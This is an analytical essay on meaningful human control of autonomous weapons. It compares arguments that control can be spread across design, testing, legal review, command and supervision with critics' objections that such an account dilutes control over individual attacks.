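# Does placing human control of weapons in design and institutions weaken it?

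## What human control of a weapon means and where it can sit

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces already use several kinds. Most participants in the debate accept that people must keep control of such weapons, but they disagree about what counts as control. Many lawyers, military officers and philosophers hold that people exercise control throughout a weapon's life, including when they design it, test it, write doctrine for it and plan its missions, as well as when it attacks. Critics such as Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, and Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, answer that this account lets a state call a weapon controlled even when nobody decides on its attacks. Governments have argued about the subject for more than a decade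 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. In November 2026, the news site Anews reported that the treaty's members had given their expert group two more years to work on it.

### What the person who activates the weapon knows

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon concerns only what the weapon does. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses this definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). The weapon's sensors measure heat, shape, speed or a radar signal. Software compares the readings with a target profile, the set of sensor characteristics that causes the system to treat something as a target, and a match triggers the strike. The weapon may be crude and need not contain any artificial intelligence. Landmines qualify, as do the close-in guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship and some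 loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they detect a target. A drone that only steers itself does not qualify, and neither does software that only advises a commander.

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) uses a similar description. Its *Rolling text* (2025) adds that a weapon still fits that description when a human operator has set the parameters of the target.

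In a hypothetical case, a commander sends a loitering munition to search ten kilometres of road for two hours and strike any troop carrier of one enemy model, which it recognises by shape and engine heat. The commander knows the target profile, the stretch of road, the time limit, the size of the warhead and whatever the latest reconnaissance has shown, but not which carrier the munition will hit, or exactly when or where. By the time it strikes, a bus may have pulled up beside the carrier, or the soldiers in the carrier may have climbed out to surrender.

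How much this ignorance matters depends on the target and the place. In the ICRC's view, activating the weapon would itself be an indiscriminate attack if the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles on that road to trigger strikes. A utility truck that soldiers have taken over is a far less suitable target for such a weapon than a troop carrier, because fleeing civilians may be driving trucks of the same shape.

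The case is also some way beyond how most autonomous weapons are used today. Armed forces generally use them against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator watching who can intervene. The ICRC sees these limits loosening, with more kinds of target and more offensive uses.

The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots would disagree about who decided to hit the carrier. The ICRC insists that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people* (2023) says that an algorithm, instead of a soldier, makes the decision to use force. Both would describe the mechanism in the same way, and the campaign's briefing even borrows the ICRC's remark, repeated in the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, that the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, not the user. But they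 use "decision" for different things. An engagement decision is the decision to apply force to a particular target at a particular time and place. The commander on the road has made that decision only in general terms, for whichever carrier turns up.

### The legal duties

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, imposes duties on states, warring parties and individuals, not on machines. Three of these duties recur throughout the debate.

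Distinction means that fighters may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians, civilian objects or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. An object is a military objective only while it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time.

A commander also has a duty of proportionality, which forbids launching an attack that can be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The commander makes this comparison before the attack, and both the harm and the advantage depend on when and where the strike happens.

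The duty of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to keep civilian harm low, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. The duty continues after launch, so the ICRC maintains that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own.

### Meaningful human control over individual attacks

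The phrase "meaningful human control" began in a criticism of British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described it as a small technical step to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on data from its own sensors, without human approval. The ministry considered this entirely legal, provided the controlling system assessed the principles of IHL appropriately and the rules of engagement were satisfied. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared the two statements, called the doctrine confused, and asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks.

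Article 36 named three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for proposing a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects. A human operator has to start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcome. The organisation also wrote that somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, so doing this "alone is clearly not sufficient human control".

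Three years later Article 36 (2016), in a background paper by its managing partner Richard Moyes, reduced the idea to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, without understanding what is going on, does not exercise control in any real sense. Moyes conceded that "meaningful" is mainly a placeholder for content that states still have to supply. He preferred it to "appropriate", the word in United States policy as quoted in the ICRC's report of a 2014 expert meeting, because he wanted a general standard and not one that varies with context. The GGE on LAWS has since chosen a standard that does vary with context, writing "context-appropriate human judgement and control" into its text of December 2025.

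The vagueness of "meaningful human control" helped the phrase spread. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, give three reasons why many states welcomed it when they had not welcomed a ban. It left room for some autonomy in weapons, people without technical training could understand it, and no one had to define "autonomy". They add that its precise meaning remains an open question.

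The words "over individual attacks" are less vague and arguably matter more, because the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to each attack. Article 36 accepts that one attack may consist of several strikes on several objects, but argues that it must have some limit in space, time or concept. Without a limit, a commander could approve a whole offensive on its broad expected results, even if some of its strikes would be unlawful on their own. Moyes infers that a machine may not go on from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* also calls for control over individual attacks and "not simply overall operations". The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* sets out an ethical counterpart, a sufficiently direct and close connection between what the user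 intends and what the weapon does in a specific attack.

But lawyers disagree about how to count attacks. The ICRC proposes that each time a weapon selects and engages a target is a separate attack, which begins when a human activates the weapon. Suppose the commander had sent a system able to strike repeatedly, and it hit four carriers in two hours. By the ICRC's count, the commander launched four attacks at once and had to judge them all beforehand. On Article 36's reasoning, it would matter whether the four carriers were travelling as one convoy. If they turned up separately, the system probably moved from one attack to the next by itself, which the phrase was meant to exclude.

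### Where people can shape an attack

Many people besides the commander influence what happens in an attack. Those who specify, build and test the weapon exercise design-stage control. Institutions exercise control through legal review, doctrine, rules of engagement, training, the chain of command and later investigation. Those who plan, launch, supervise or can stop a particular attack exercise engagement-stage control.

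**Specification and data.** Engineers and procurement officials choose the sensors and either write the target profile or pick the data from which software will learn it. They also decide whether anyone can stop the weapon after launch and whether it disables itself after a set time. In the example, they determine what the munition will classify as a troop carrier, but they cannot know which roads it will search, what the local population drives, or how the enemy will disguise its vehicles. The GGE on LAWS wants states to prevent bias in data sets as far as possible, but a data set that is adequate for one country's roads may be inadequate for another's.

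**Testing.** Testers can measure how often the munition mistakes something else for a carrier in the light, weather and terrain they have tried. Their superiors can then decide whether it is reliable enough, and within what limits. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats tests in realistic and variable environments as essential to meaningful human control. Testers can imitate an enemy who deceives the sensors, but they cannot know what a real enemy will try. The ICRC considers these weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, partly because of hacking, deception and countermeasures. Swarms are even harder to test because their members may together behave in ways nobody designed, and testers can then give only probabilities of what the swarm will do. A weapon that keeps learning after activation may also stop behaving as it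 did in tests.

**Legal review.** Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Reviewers can reject the munition or attach conditions, such as a ban on using it near towns. They assess its normal or expected use. They can't judge whether a strike on this road would be proportionate, because they don't know what the military situation will be or which bystanders will be there. If a later modification changes how the munition selects targets, the state has to review it again.

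**Doctrine.** Senior officers turn such conditions into orders. They set who may authorise the munition, against which targets and after what checks, and they make sure operators learn its limits. These rules cover a whole class of operations, and officers write them without a specific location in mind.

During **mission planning**, planners set the area, the duration, the type of target and the number of strikes the weapon may make by itself for a particular mission. Article 36's rule of thumb is that a larger area and a longer time mean less control when the environments are equally complex. The condition matters because a wide stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small patch of land. A planner who cuts the search from two hours to ten minutes rules out many of the changes that could happen on the road during the search, but still doesn't know who will drive onto it in those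 ten minutes.

At **activation**, the commander can still check the latest reports and decline to launch. For a weapon that needs no approval for each strike, this is the last point at which a person must act for the attack to happen. The ICRC therefore expects commanders to assess every possible strike across the whole area and period, including all reasonably foreseeable changes in circumstances, and thinks they can do so only under tight limits. The commander still cannot see the particular carrier or what will be around it at the moment of impact.

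**Supervision.** A supervisor may see the actual carrier and the bus beside it, which nobody earlier in the sequence could have known about, and call off the strike. But the link to the weapon must hold, the weapon must be slow enough for a person to react, and the supervisor may have only the weapon's own sensors to go by.

In an investigation after the attack, people can establish what the munition hit, hold someone to account, and correct the target profile or the rules. They know the outcome by then, but if the software is opaque, they may never learn why the system mistook one vehicle for another. Their decisions can affect only later attacks.

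The earlier a decision comes, the more attacks it governs and the less anyone knows about each one. Defenders of distributed control think that decisions made by many people at several stages, early and late, can together amount to real control. Some philosophers say real control requires that the weapon's behaviour respond to human moral reasons and that its outcomes be traceable to a person who understands the weapon. Critics fear nominal control, an arrangement that officials describe as human control although no person in it can shape or stop the attack.

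### What "dilution" can mean

Dilution is the objection that counting earlier or institutional decisions as control leads people to demand less control at the engagement stage. The word covers three different claims, and a reply to one may not answer the others.

The most sweeping claim, that earlier decisions are not control at all, is hard to sustain. On this view, the engineer who writes the target profile builds a tool, and control starts only when somebody uses it. Stop Killer Robots comes close to this view when it says that an algorithm makes the decision. But an engineer who narrows the profile so that it no longer matches civilian trucks deliberately changes what the weapon will hit. Article 36 itself lists predictable, reliable and transparent technology among the elements of human control, alongside information, timely judgement and accountability, and says that these elements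 contribute cumulatively.

A more modest claim is that earlier decisions are a form of control but cannot replace control at the engagement stage. This is much closer to what the main critics have written. Article 36 calls for a sufficient level of each of its elements of control, so excellent testing would not make up for the lack of a timely human judgement about the attack. The ICRC likewise asks states to keep the duties of testing and predictability in the text, along with a separate requirement of human judgement and control and its operational measures. Designers do matter, but critics who make this claim already accept that, so a defender of distributed control has to show that a decision made in advance can serve the same purpose as one made at the time.

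The remaining claim is that, even if the distributed account is sound in theory, governments may use it to promise human control while they prepare for weapons that attack without it. This suspicion lay behind Article 36's 2013 complaint. Moyes later described how governments could do this without deceit. As weapons operate over larger areas and for longer, officials may read "an attack" more and more broadly, until one human judgement covers what would once have needed many, and human legal judgement is, in his word, "diluted". He did not think national legal reviews were a sufficient safeguard, because the weapon under review would itself be helping to loosen the test that reviewers applied. Analysing the concept of control cannot establish or refute the claim about governments, which depends on what they have written into their policies and done with their weapons.

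## The case for spreading control across design, command and oversight

Philosophers, military lawyers and officers have argued that decisions made in advance can substitute for decisions made during an attack, and some governments have taken similar positions. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), the Netherlands held that commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. The United States avoids the word "control". Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, reports that US delegates to the CCW expert group find "meaningful human control" ambiguous and think the real issue is whether machines help to carry out what commanders and operators intend.

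Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. People control a machine's behaviour when that behaviour responds to their reasons, and when at least one of them understands the machine and accepts responsibility for what it does. They do not have to be near the machine or operating it.
2. In ordinary military operations, many people decide what to attack, with which weapon and under what limits, and they decide most of this before anyone releases a weapon.
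3. These operations are under human control, even when the person who releases the weapon has checked neither the target nor the law.
4. The designers, commanders and operators of an autonomous weapon can also settle beforehand what it will attack, where and for how long.
5. An autonomous weapon can therefore be under meaningful human control although nobody decides on each strike as it happens.

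No single author defends all five statements, and some of those who supply the evidence stop short of the conclusion.

### Control by people who are not there

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, worked out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* what it would mean for an absent person to be in control. They took their idea of control from the debate on free will, in which the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for their everyday actions only if they have "guidance control".

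Guidance control has two parts. First, the process that leads a person to act must respond to reasons, so that in a wide enough range of situations the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. A man whose agoraphobia stops him from going outside, even to make an easy rescue in the street, fails this test. Second, the process must be the person's own, which it is not if somebody has brainwashed him. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the coin part of his own process and cannot blame it for the result.

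Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, which means they think people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes. For a compatibilist, handing part of a decision to a machine does not have to end human responsibility for it, as it might if responsibility depended on a special human power to step outside the chain of causes. A compatibilist can treat the weapon, its operators and the screens between them as one process through which people act. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do so, and turn each part of guidance control into a condition that the whole process must meet.

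The first is the tracking condition, which requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human moral reasons in the circumstances. The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that a person knows something only if she would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Similarly, a targeting system tracks whether children are present at the target if it would register them if they were there and would not register them if they were absent.

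To be under human control, a weapon has to track both the facts and the moral reasons of the people behind it. If the figures at the target were young men carrying explosives and not children, the commander's reasons would change, and so should the system's behaviour. A record of correct answers does not prove that a system does this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly, until researchers found that it relied on snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Software that works with probabilities can still meet the requirement, but somebody has to set a threshold for how reliable it must be.

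The second, the tracing condition, requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person in design or use who understands the system and their own moral responsibility for it. The standard example is a drunk driver, who may be incapable of responsible action at the moment of the crash. We still hold him responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from one person's earlier choices to those of several people.

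Neither condition depends on where the person is. A weapon may track the reasons of designers, programmers, legislators or policy-makers, and it can be under control even if it does not always track the operator's reasons. People can therefore have control from a distance in space or time, and may lack it even when they are present. They can also gain control by changing the surroundings. For example, a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may be under control on a road with a separate lane for cyclists.

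The theory still requires at least one person to both understand the weapon and accept responsibility for its use. Suppose that the programmers know a weapon's limits well but assume that commanders will take responsibility for using it. The commanders do, but they overestimate what the weapon can do because nobody trained them properly. Everyone means well, but the weapon is outside meaningful human control because the understanding and the sense of responsibility belong to different people. However, a commander who knowingly uses an incapable weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy the theory's two conditions, because control in this sense means that someone is responsible for the attack, even if the attack is unlawful. Other researchers later derived four properties from the two conditions that are more practical to apply.

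### Who decides on an air strike

*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) starts from military practice. For this research, commissioned by the Dutch ministries of defence and foreign affairs, Ekelhof took part in targeting courses and war games, observed exercises, and talked to more than fifty practitioners, including planners, intelligence officers, operators and legal advisers.

NATO's targeting procedure has six phases, and most decisions about what to attack are made long before anyone fires. The alliance's council first approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or military supplies, and a joint force commander turns the political aims into military tasks. In the second phase, staff develop individual targets, which can take many months. They study how parts of the enemy's system depend on each other, check the intelligence, and compare each target with the law and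 the commander's aims. They then present the targets to a board that includes legal and political advisers, and the commander approves, rejects or suspends each one. Specialists then work out which weapon to use and estimate the harm to civilians, and the commander assigns the target to a unit. Nobody releases a weapon until the fifth phase, and in the sixth, staff assess the results. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence personnel do roughly 85 to 90 per cent of the targeting work.

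*Autonomous weapons*, an ICRC blog post that gives its author's views and not the organisation's, follows one mission through to the pilot. An F-16 is to bomb a military compound with satellite-guided bombs. Before take-off the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim point, an estimate of civilian harm, a recommended mix of weapons and a weather forecast. The estimate is low if the crew takes certain precautions. The forecast is for a cloudy night with heavy rain, so the pilot will typically not see the target.

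The pilot loads the coordinates and flies to where the bomb can reach them. The bomb's computer suggests the best moment for release, and the pilot presses the switch. Because the risk to civilians is low, commanders may let the pilot release it without asking for approval again. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or assesses whether the attack is lawful, and has to trust the aircraft's computer, the bomb's guidance system and the superiors who validated the target. Pilots who go after targets that appear unexpectedly may know even less, and sometimes don't know the type of target.

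Ekelhof leaves open whether pressing the switch amounts to meaningful human control. The act may be too uninformed to count, or it may count because the pilot expects a particular effect on a known target. She suspects that this is the wrong question, and would ask how the military organisation as a whole controls its critical targeting decisions. She argues that several people make these decisions at several points, some before anyone has considered which weapon to use, whereas the usual debate assumes an ultimate decision when someone pulls the trigger. She therefore calls control "distributed", and warns that new rules based on a mistaken picture of targeting could weaken the existing law.

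Ekelhof's study is good evidence that the person who releases a weapon may decide very little, but it is weaker evidence about autonomous weapons. In her example, somebody chose a particular compound at known coordinates before the aircraft took off, whereas a commander who sends a loitering munition along a road has chosen only a type of vehicle and a stretch of road. Ekelhof also left defensive systems such as Phalanx and Patriot out of her analysis because crews use them without an elaborate targeting process. These systems are among the autonomous weapons that armed forces already have, so the process she describes is missing from some of the cases where it would be most relevant.

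### Judgement embedded over a weapon's life

The legal scholar Lena Trabucco sees human control as a series of judgements that different groups, each with its own decisions to make, build into a weapon and its use. She includes the people who build the weapon, whom NATO's targeting cycle does not cover. Her three-part series for the journal *International Law Studies* has one article on each stage of a weapon's life, and she summarises it in Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*.

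| People | Stage | Their decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Software designers and developers | Design and development | Which learning technique and training data to use, how to structure the software, how to test it, and how the interface presents information |
| Commanders | Operational deployment | Whether to use the weapon at all; the area, duration and categories of target; rules of engagement; training, maintenance, monitoring and, if necessary, a new legal review after substantial changes |
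| Operators | Tactical engagement | Whether to authorise updates or adjustments, whether the system is behaving as it should, and whether to terminate an engagement |

Developers' choices have legal effects even if nobody involved is thinking about law. A system trained on unrepresentative data may systematically misidentify targets, which undermines the principle of distinction. If legal advisers join the project late, the engineers will in effect have made decisions about IHL compliance by themselves. Trabucco wants lawyers to work with the engineers from the beginning.

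She thinks that commanders get too little attention in the debate. The limits they place on a mission can have more effect than a last-minute intervention. Commanders do not need to write code, any more than they need to know the physics of a bullet, but somebody has to tell them how and when the system is likely to fail. Even then, they will not know everything about how it will perform.

By contrast, operators in some ways have the least control of the three groups, because the system may work too fast for them or leave them with nothing to do for hours. The wording of an interface's warnings can also change what they decide. In an earlier article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Trabucco noted that an operator may react differently to a 95 per cent chance that a target is an enemy than to a 5 per cent chance that it is not.

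That article opens with an imaginary strike. A drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote place, predicts that the vehicle will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds, and sends its operators a request to strike. With one second left, it fires while they are still deliberating, and six noncombatants die. Trabucco thinks it would be a mistake to ask only whether the operator was in control, because developers had designed the drone and a campaign planner had authorised it to strike in remote areas. The example shows how much can depend on these earlier decisions. It does not show successful control, though, since the drone fired without the approval it had requested. Trabucco's framework identifies where people could exercise judgement, and she warns against assuming that they have.

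### Limits set before launch

The philosopher Wood (2026) goes further than the others. He argues that people can permissibly use "off-the-loop" systems, which nobody can guide or override after deployment, and keep them under meaningful human control.

Wood first argues that if control required a person to direct each attack, armies would have to give up anti-missile defences and the systems that protect vehicles from incoming fire, many of which have been in use for decades. The requirement could even rule out ordinary weapons that scatter explosives over an area, because nobody can foresee exactly what each piece will hit. He therefore calls it a ban in disguise. Roff, one of the early writers on meaningful human control, also rejects a narrow reading of the idea. Roff wrote on the subject with Richard Moyes of Article 36 in 2016, and says in a piece for the Center for Ethics and the Rule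 of Law that the idea never entailed physical control over a weapon, and that "it is appropriate that we view it beyond limited engagements".

Wood argues that people can narrow what a weapon can do until the remaining possibilities match what they intend. The simplest limits are physical. A weapon with a range of five miles will not hit a city fifty miles away, and one that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building. Commanders can then choose when and where to use the weapon.

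Take an anti-tank weapon that relies on radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. Its users can keep it away from farmland, or send it at night, when farmers are at home and enemy tanks are still deployed. They can also adjust its targeting, for instance by requiring several sensors to agree, raising the confidence threshold or loading a list of markings that identify objects it must not strike.

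All these choices belong to what the writer Sean Welsh called the "policy loop", in which people set the rules that a weapon follows. The "firing loop" is the execution of those rules. For Wood, meaningful control depends on the policy loop. If a combatant wants every armoured vehicle in one grid square destroyed and sends a weapon that can do this, each strike carries out the combatant's intention. Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending", even if it hits a bulldozer by mistake, provided that the combatant knew of the risk and took precautions. He compares it with a grenade that a soldier throws into a building from which enemies are firing. If the grenade kills a civilian inside, the soldier still controlled the weapon, though not the outcome.

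His opposite category is the "will-offloading" system. Software that recommends targets can be one if the people who receive its advice simply defer to it. On this view, an officer who approves every strike may exercise less control than a commander who launches a weapon that nobody can recall.

Wood attaches several conditions. Users must understand the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do and to set limits that suit its weaknesses. Those limits should be narrow in area and time, and precautions should become more extensive as the distance and delay between launch and impact grow. He excludes weapons that learn in the field. He assumes good faith, meaning that developers and states are at least trying to comply with the law and review their weapons properly, because no rule would restrain people who act in bad faith. That may be true, but it does not answer the charge that governments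 will use a broad account of control to require less of it. Wood adds that he is not recommending off-the-loop weapons, and that other legal or moral principles may count against them.

Wood also rejects part of the tracking condition. He argues that a thermostat does what its owner wants, although it cannot respond to moral reasons. If the owner forgets to turn up the heat for a colleague with a medical condition, the owner has failed morally, but the thermostat was under control throughout. Likewise, Wood says, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun while using it criminally. He adds that international law does not require a weapon to track reasons, because nobody expects weapons to make decisions. Control in Wood's sense is much easier to achieve than in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, but it provides less assurance, because a user can be grossly negligent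 and still have the weapon under control.

### Command in place of control

Some writers would replace the word "control" with "command". Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposed that people write "advance control directives" before they deploy an autonomous system. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in a chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, use the phrase differently and base it on mission command. This way of leading goes back to the Prussian army, and NATO has adopted it as its overall philosophy. The commander states the purpose of a mission, the desired result, the limits and the acceptable risk. Subordinates decide how to carry it out and have a duty to use their initiative within those bounds.

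Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to treat machines in a similar way. They see a conflict between close control of a system and its autonomy, and they point to two military drawbacks of control. A system that needs a constant link to its operator is vulnerable to jamming, and a person who intervenes directly slows a process whose main advantage is speed. Under their model, a machine could divide its task and delegate the parts to other machines. The people in charge would be accountable through the military unit's established rules and doctrine.

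How far mission command applies to machines is uncertain even on their own account. They judge that machines can meet its principles of competence and risk acceptance but not mutual trust. Their answer is "yes and no" for shared understanding, the commander's intent, orders and disciplined initiative.

In their fictional example, a commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in an uncrewed vehicle. The vehicle has orders to stay concealed and to report any detour that would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7 per cent. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, but it goes ahead because the purpose of the mission is to save the soldier's life. The commander finds out partway through the detour and approves it. This approach is reasonable for a medical evacuation, but it doesn't transfer easily to weapons, because a commander who learns of a detour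 can still cancel it but can't undo a strike that has already hit people.

### What people still have to do during an attack

Asaro thinks a human operator must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack, while Roorda thinks nobody has to be involved at that stage if commanders have followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require a person at the scene, but they do not think existing procedures are enough. A commander would have to judge the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with international humanitarian law in that place, its resistance to hacking, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, and how well they are trained. Commanders may be unable to judge all this even if it is their official duty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that today's systems cannot track the relevant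 reasons on a changing battlefield, and that a weapon which starts attacks there without human supervision is not under meaningful human control. They leave open whether a future weapon might be under such control in the right kind of operation.

Ekelhof sets no minimum for the person who releases the weapon. She says the pilot's part is small but not negligible, and that it may be very different when the target appears unexpectedly. In her view, "meaningful human control" could still mark the threshold of acceptable conduct, provided people apply it to the whole process. She also warns that careless use of autonomous technology in targeting could lead to an unacceptable loss of control.

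Trabucco regards operators as essential and expects them to guide the system, observe it and terminate engagements that go wrong. In her article for the Modern War Institute, she accepts that approving each engagement would count as meaningful control, but says it would defeat the purpose of having an autonomous weapon. Supervision alone probably falls short, and she explicitly declines to claim that all the stages together, including the earlier ones, amount to meaningful human control.

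Hepworth and colleagues want the machine's behaviour to remain observable and the machine to report to the commander when it reaches a limit, although their example allows it to continue if the report fails. Everything Wood requires of people comes before launch.

The difference matters if the loitering munition searching ten kilometres of road has no link to an operator and a bus pulls up beside the troop carrier just before the strike. Wood could still call the munition controlled if the commander understood it, had foreseen that this might happen and had limited the search accordingly. The operator in Trabucco's account could not observe or stop the strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would probably say the munition was outside human control because it could not respond to the bus, unless the planners had chosen a stretch of road where no bus could appear.

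## The case that spreading control removes people from the decision to attack

Critics of distributed control would say that nobody decided to fire on a troop carrier with a bus beside it, because the commander's only decision came before the bus arrived. They have four reasons for refusing to call this human control. Officials who count earlier control may stop requiring any control later (substitution). A designer or planner does not decide about the particular attack (specificity). If many people each contribute a little, none of them may take responsibility for the deaths (dispersal). And some critics hold that a person must decide on each use of lethal force, however well the weapon performs. People often treat these arguments as one, but they support different demands, and a defender can't answer them all in the same way.

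### Counting earlier control in place of later control

Human Rights Watch, which co-founded Stop Killer Robots, was using the substitution argument by 2016. It objected to the phrase "appropriate human judgement", which it said the United States and Israel favoured. According to Fortune (2016), it feared that the phrase could let states build in judgement only when they design and deploy a weapon, not while it operates. Such a state could truthfully claim that people had exercised judgement, even though it required none during an attack.

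Treaty language can leave room for this even if its drafters did not intend it. Article 36 (2019) commented on the principles in the final report of that year's CCW meeting, one of which provides that human-machine interaction may take place "at various stages of the life cycle of a weapon" and should ensure that any use of the weapon would be lawful. A government could read this as a duty to involve people at every stage or as permission to choose the stages. In March 2026, as the women's peace organisation WILPF reported, the United States refused to accept "human control" in the expert group's text and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", which does not specify a stage either.

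*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper by Roff and Moyes, had already set out what people should do at each stage. Before a war, they should build control into design, development, procurement and training. During the fighting, commanders should control attacks. Afterwards, someone has to hold people accountable if the earlier measures have failed. Roff and Moyes write that fully addressing a lack of control during attacks requires considering how the weapon was developed. The paper also contains Roff's remark about viewing control "beyond limited engagements", which seemed to put Roff close to Wood's position.

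But Roff and Moyes want the rest for the sake of control over attacks. Reliable and transparent technology cannot ensure control by itself, because control also depends on knowing what users want to achieve and avoid, and what else is present where the weapon will operate. A perfectly reliable munition would hit the troop carrier whether or not the bus was beside it.

Roff and Moyes also place control over attacks at the tactical level of war, below the operational and strategic levels, because it is the lowest level at which someone has to apply the law. On their account, a state cannot show that people controlled an attack by pointing to orders from an operational or strategic commander. The looser reading of "an attack" that Moyes feared could also leave commanders with too little information to predict the results.

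Roff and Moyes ask for less during an attack than the slogan of control over individual attacks may suggest. A person must start the weapon while the information behind the decision is still relevant. After that, there should be some way to intervene in time, but they are unclear about who or what should do it. They allow for intervention by "another system, process, or human", yet a few lines later they say it is key that some person be able to intervene. They do not ask anyone to approve each strike. The commander on the road might meet their conditions if the reconnaissance was recent and the munition could break off its attack when a bus appeared. A munition that went on to a second attack without a new human order would not meet them.

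### The objection to the Dutch approach

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Amoroso and Tamburrini think the Netherlands asks too little when it counts planning an attack as control, an approach also called the "wider loop". They accept that this may work for deliberate targeting, in which planners already know of a military objective and its location. But they find it largely unhelpful for dynamic targeting, in which forces pursue targets that turn up during a mission, because the planners had no particular target to decide about.

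Amoroso and Tamburrini's main objection is that the Dutch approach leaves the weapon with autonomy that no human restrains after launch. If there are civilians in the area, the state still has a duty of care towards them, but no one can influence events to fulfil it. The problem is worse with loitering weapons, because the conditions that justified the launch may change while the weapon is still searching. Amoroso and Tamburrini also quote a similar criticism from the ICRC, which wrote in 2019 that neither control "in the wider loop" nor the idea of carrying out the intentions of commanders and operators adequately captures what IHL requires.

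"Unrestrained" is too strong if the planners have limited the area, the time and the type of target. The munition on the road cannot fly to the next town or attack a bridge. But the objection still holds within those limits, because nobody can respond to the bus.

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a model in which the required level of human control varies with the weapon and its use, and they criticise proposals that impose one strict rule on every weapon. Even for deliberate targeting, they want an operator to confirm that nothing relevant has changed since the planning stage. They would accept less control for defensive systems such as Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which could fire under the supervision of someone able to abort the attack. They rule out any weapon that selects and attacks targets after activation with no further human involvement.

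### Deciding about a particular attack

In 2025 the chair of the CCW expert group asked participants whether human control must be direct, or whether indirect control, including control before the weapon selects and engages a target, can sometimes be enough. Human Rights Watch answered in May that absolute human control is not required, but that it could hardly say more without knowing what "direct" and "indirect" meant. The chair's background paper seemed to treat a kill switch as direct control and pre-set parameters as indirect.

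Human Rights Watch thought that either a kill switch or preset parameters could fail. A kill switch is only meaningful if the operator has enough time to use it. Parameters may be poorly chosen, and their effectiveness also depends on how far ahead people set them. The organization concluded that people should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before". For example, the user of a weapon has to judge proportionality at the time of a specific attack, in complex surroundings that change quickly.

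The statement does not specify how long before an attack a human can make the decision. If an attack begins when a human activates the weapon, as the ICRC proposes, then a decision at activation is a decision at the time of the attack, even if the munition strikes two hours later. If Human Rights Watch means the moment of the strike, hardly any autonomous weapon would meet the requirement, and it is hard to see what the organization conceded by not requiring absolute control. The acceptable interval probably depends on how quickly conditions in the area change, so it could be longer at sea than on a road. Lawyers also disagree about how far in advance a commander can make the judgements that IHL requires.

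The specificity argument is stronger for weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) argues that combatants have no stable, universal target profile. Whether someone is a fighter, a civilian or a soldier trying to surrender depends on the context, and the campaign believes humans have to make that judgement. An engineer can describe a troop carrier's shape and engine heat years in advance, but no comparable description covers everyone who may lawfully be attacked.

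Defenders of distributed control may answer that commanders can keep a weapon away from places where such judgements are difficult. Human Rights Watch does not expect such limits to last. Its speaker recalled that supporters of cluster munitions often said they would be safe to use against tanks in a desert, but that states which had them then used them repeatedly in cities and towns. The organization argues that the level of human control should determine whether a place is suitable for the weapon, not the other way round. This history is a good reason to doubt that armies will keep to the limits they promise, but it doesn't show that a commander who does keep to them lacks control.

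### Taking responsibility for a death

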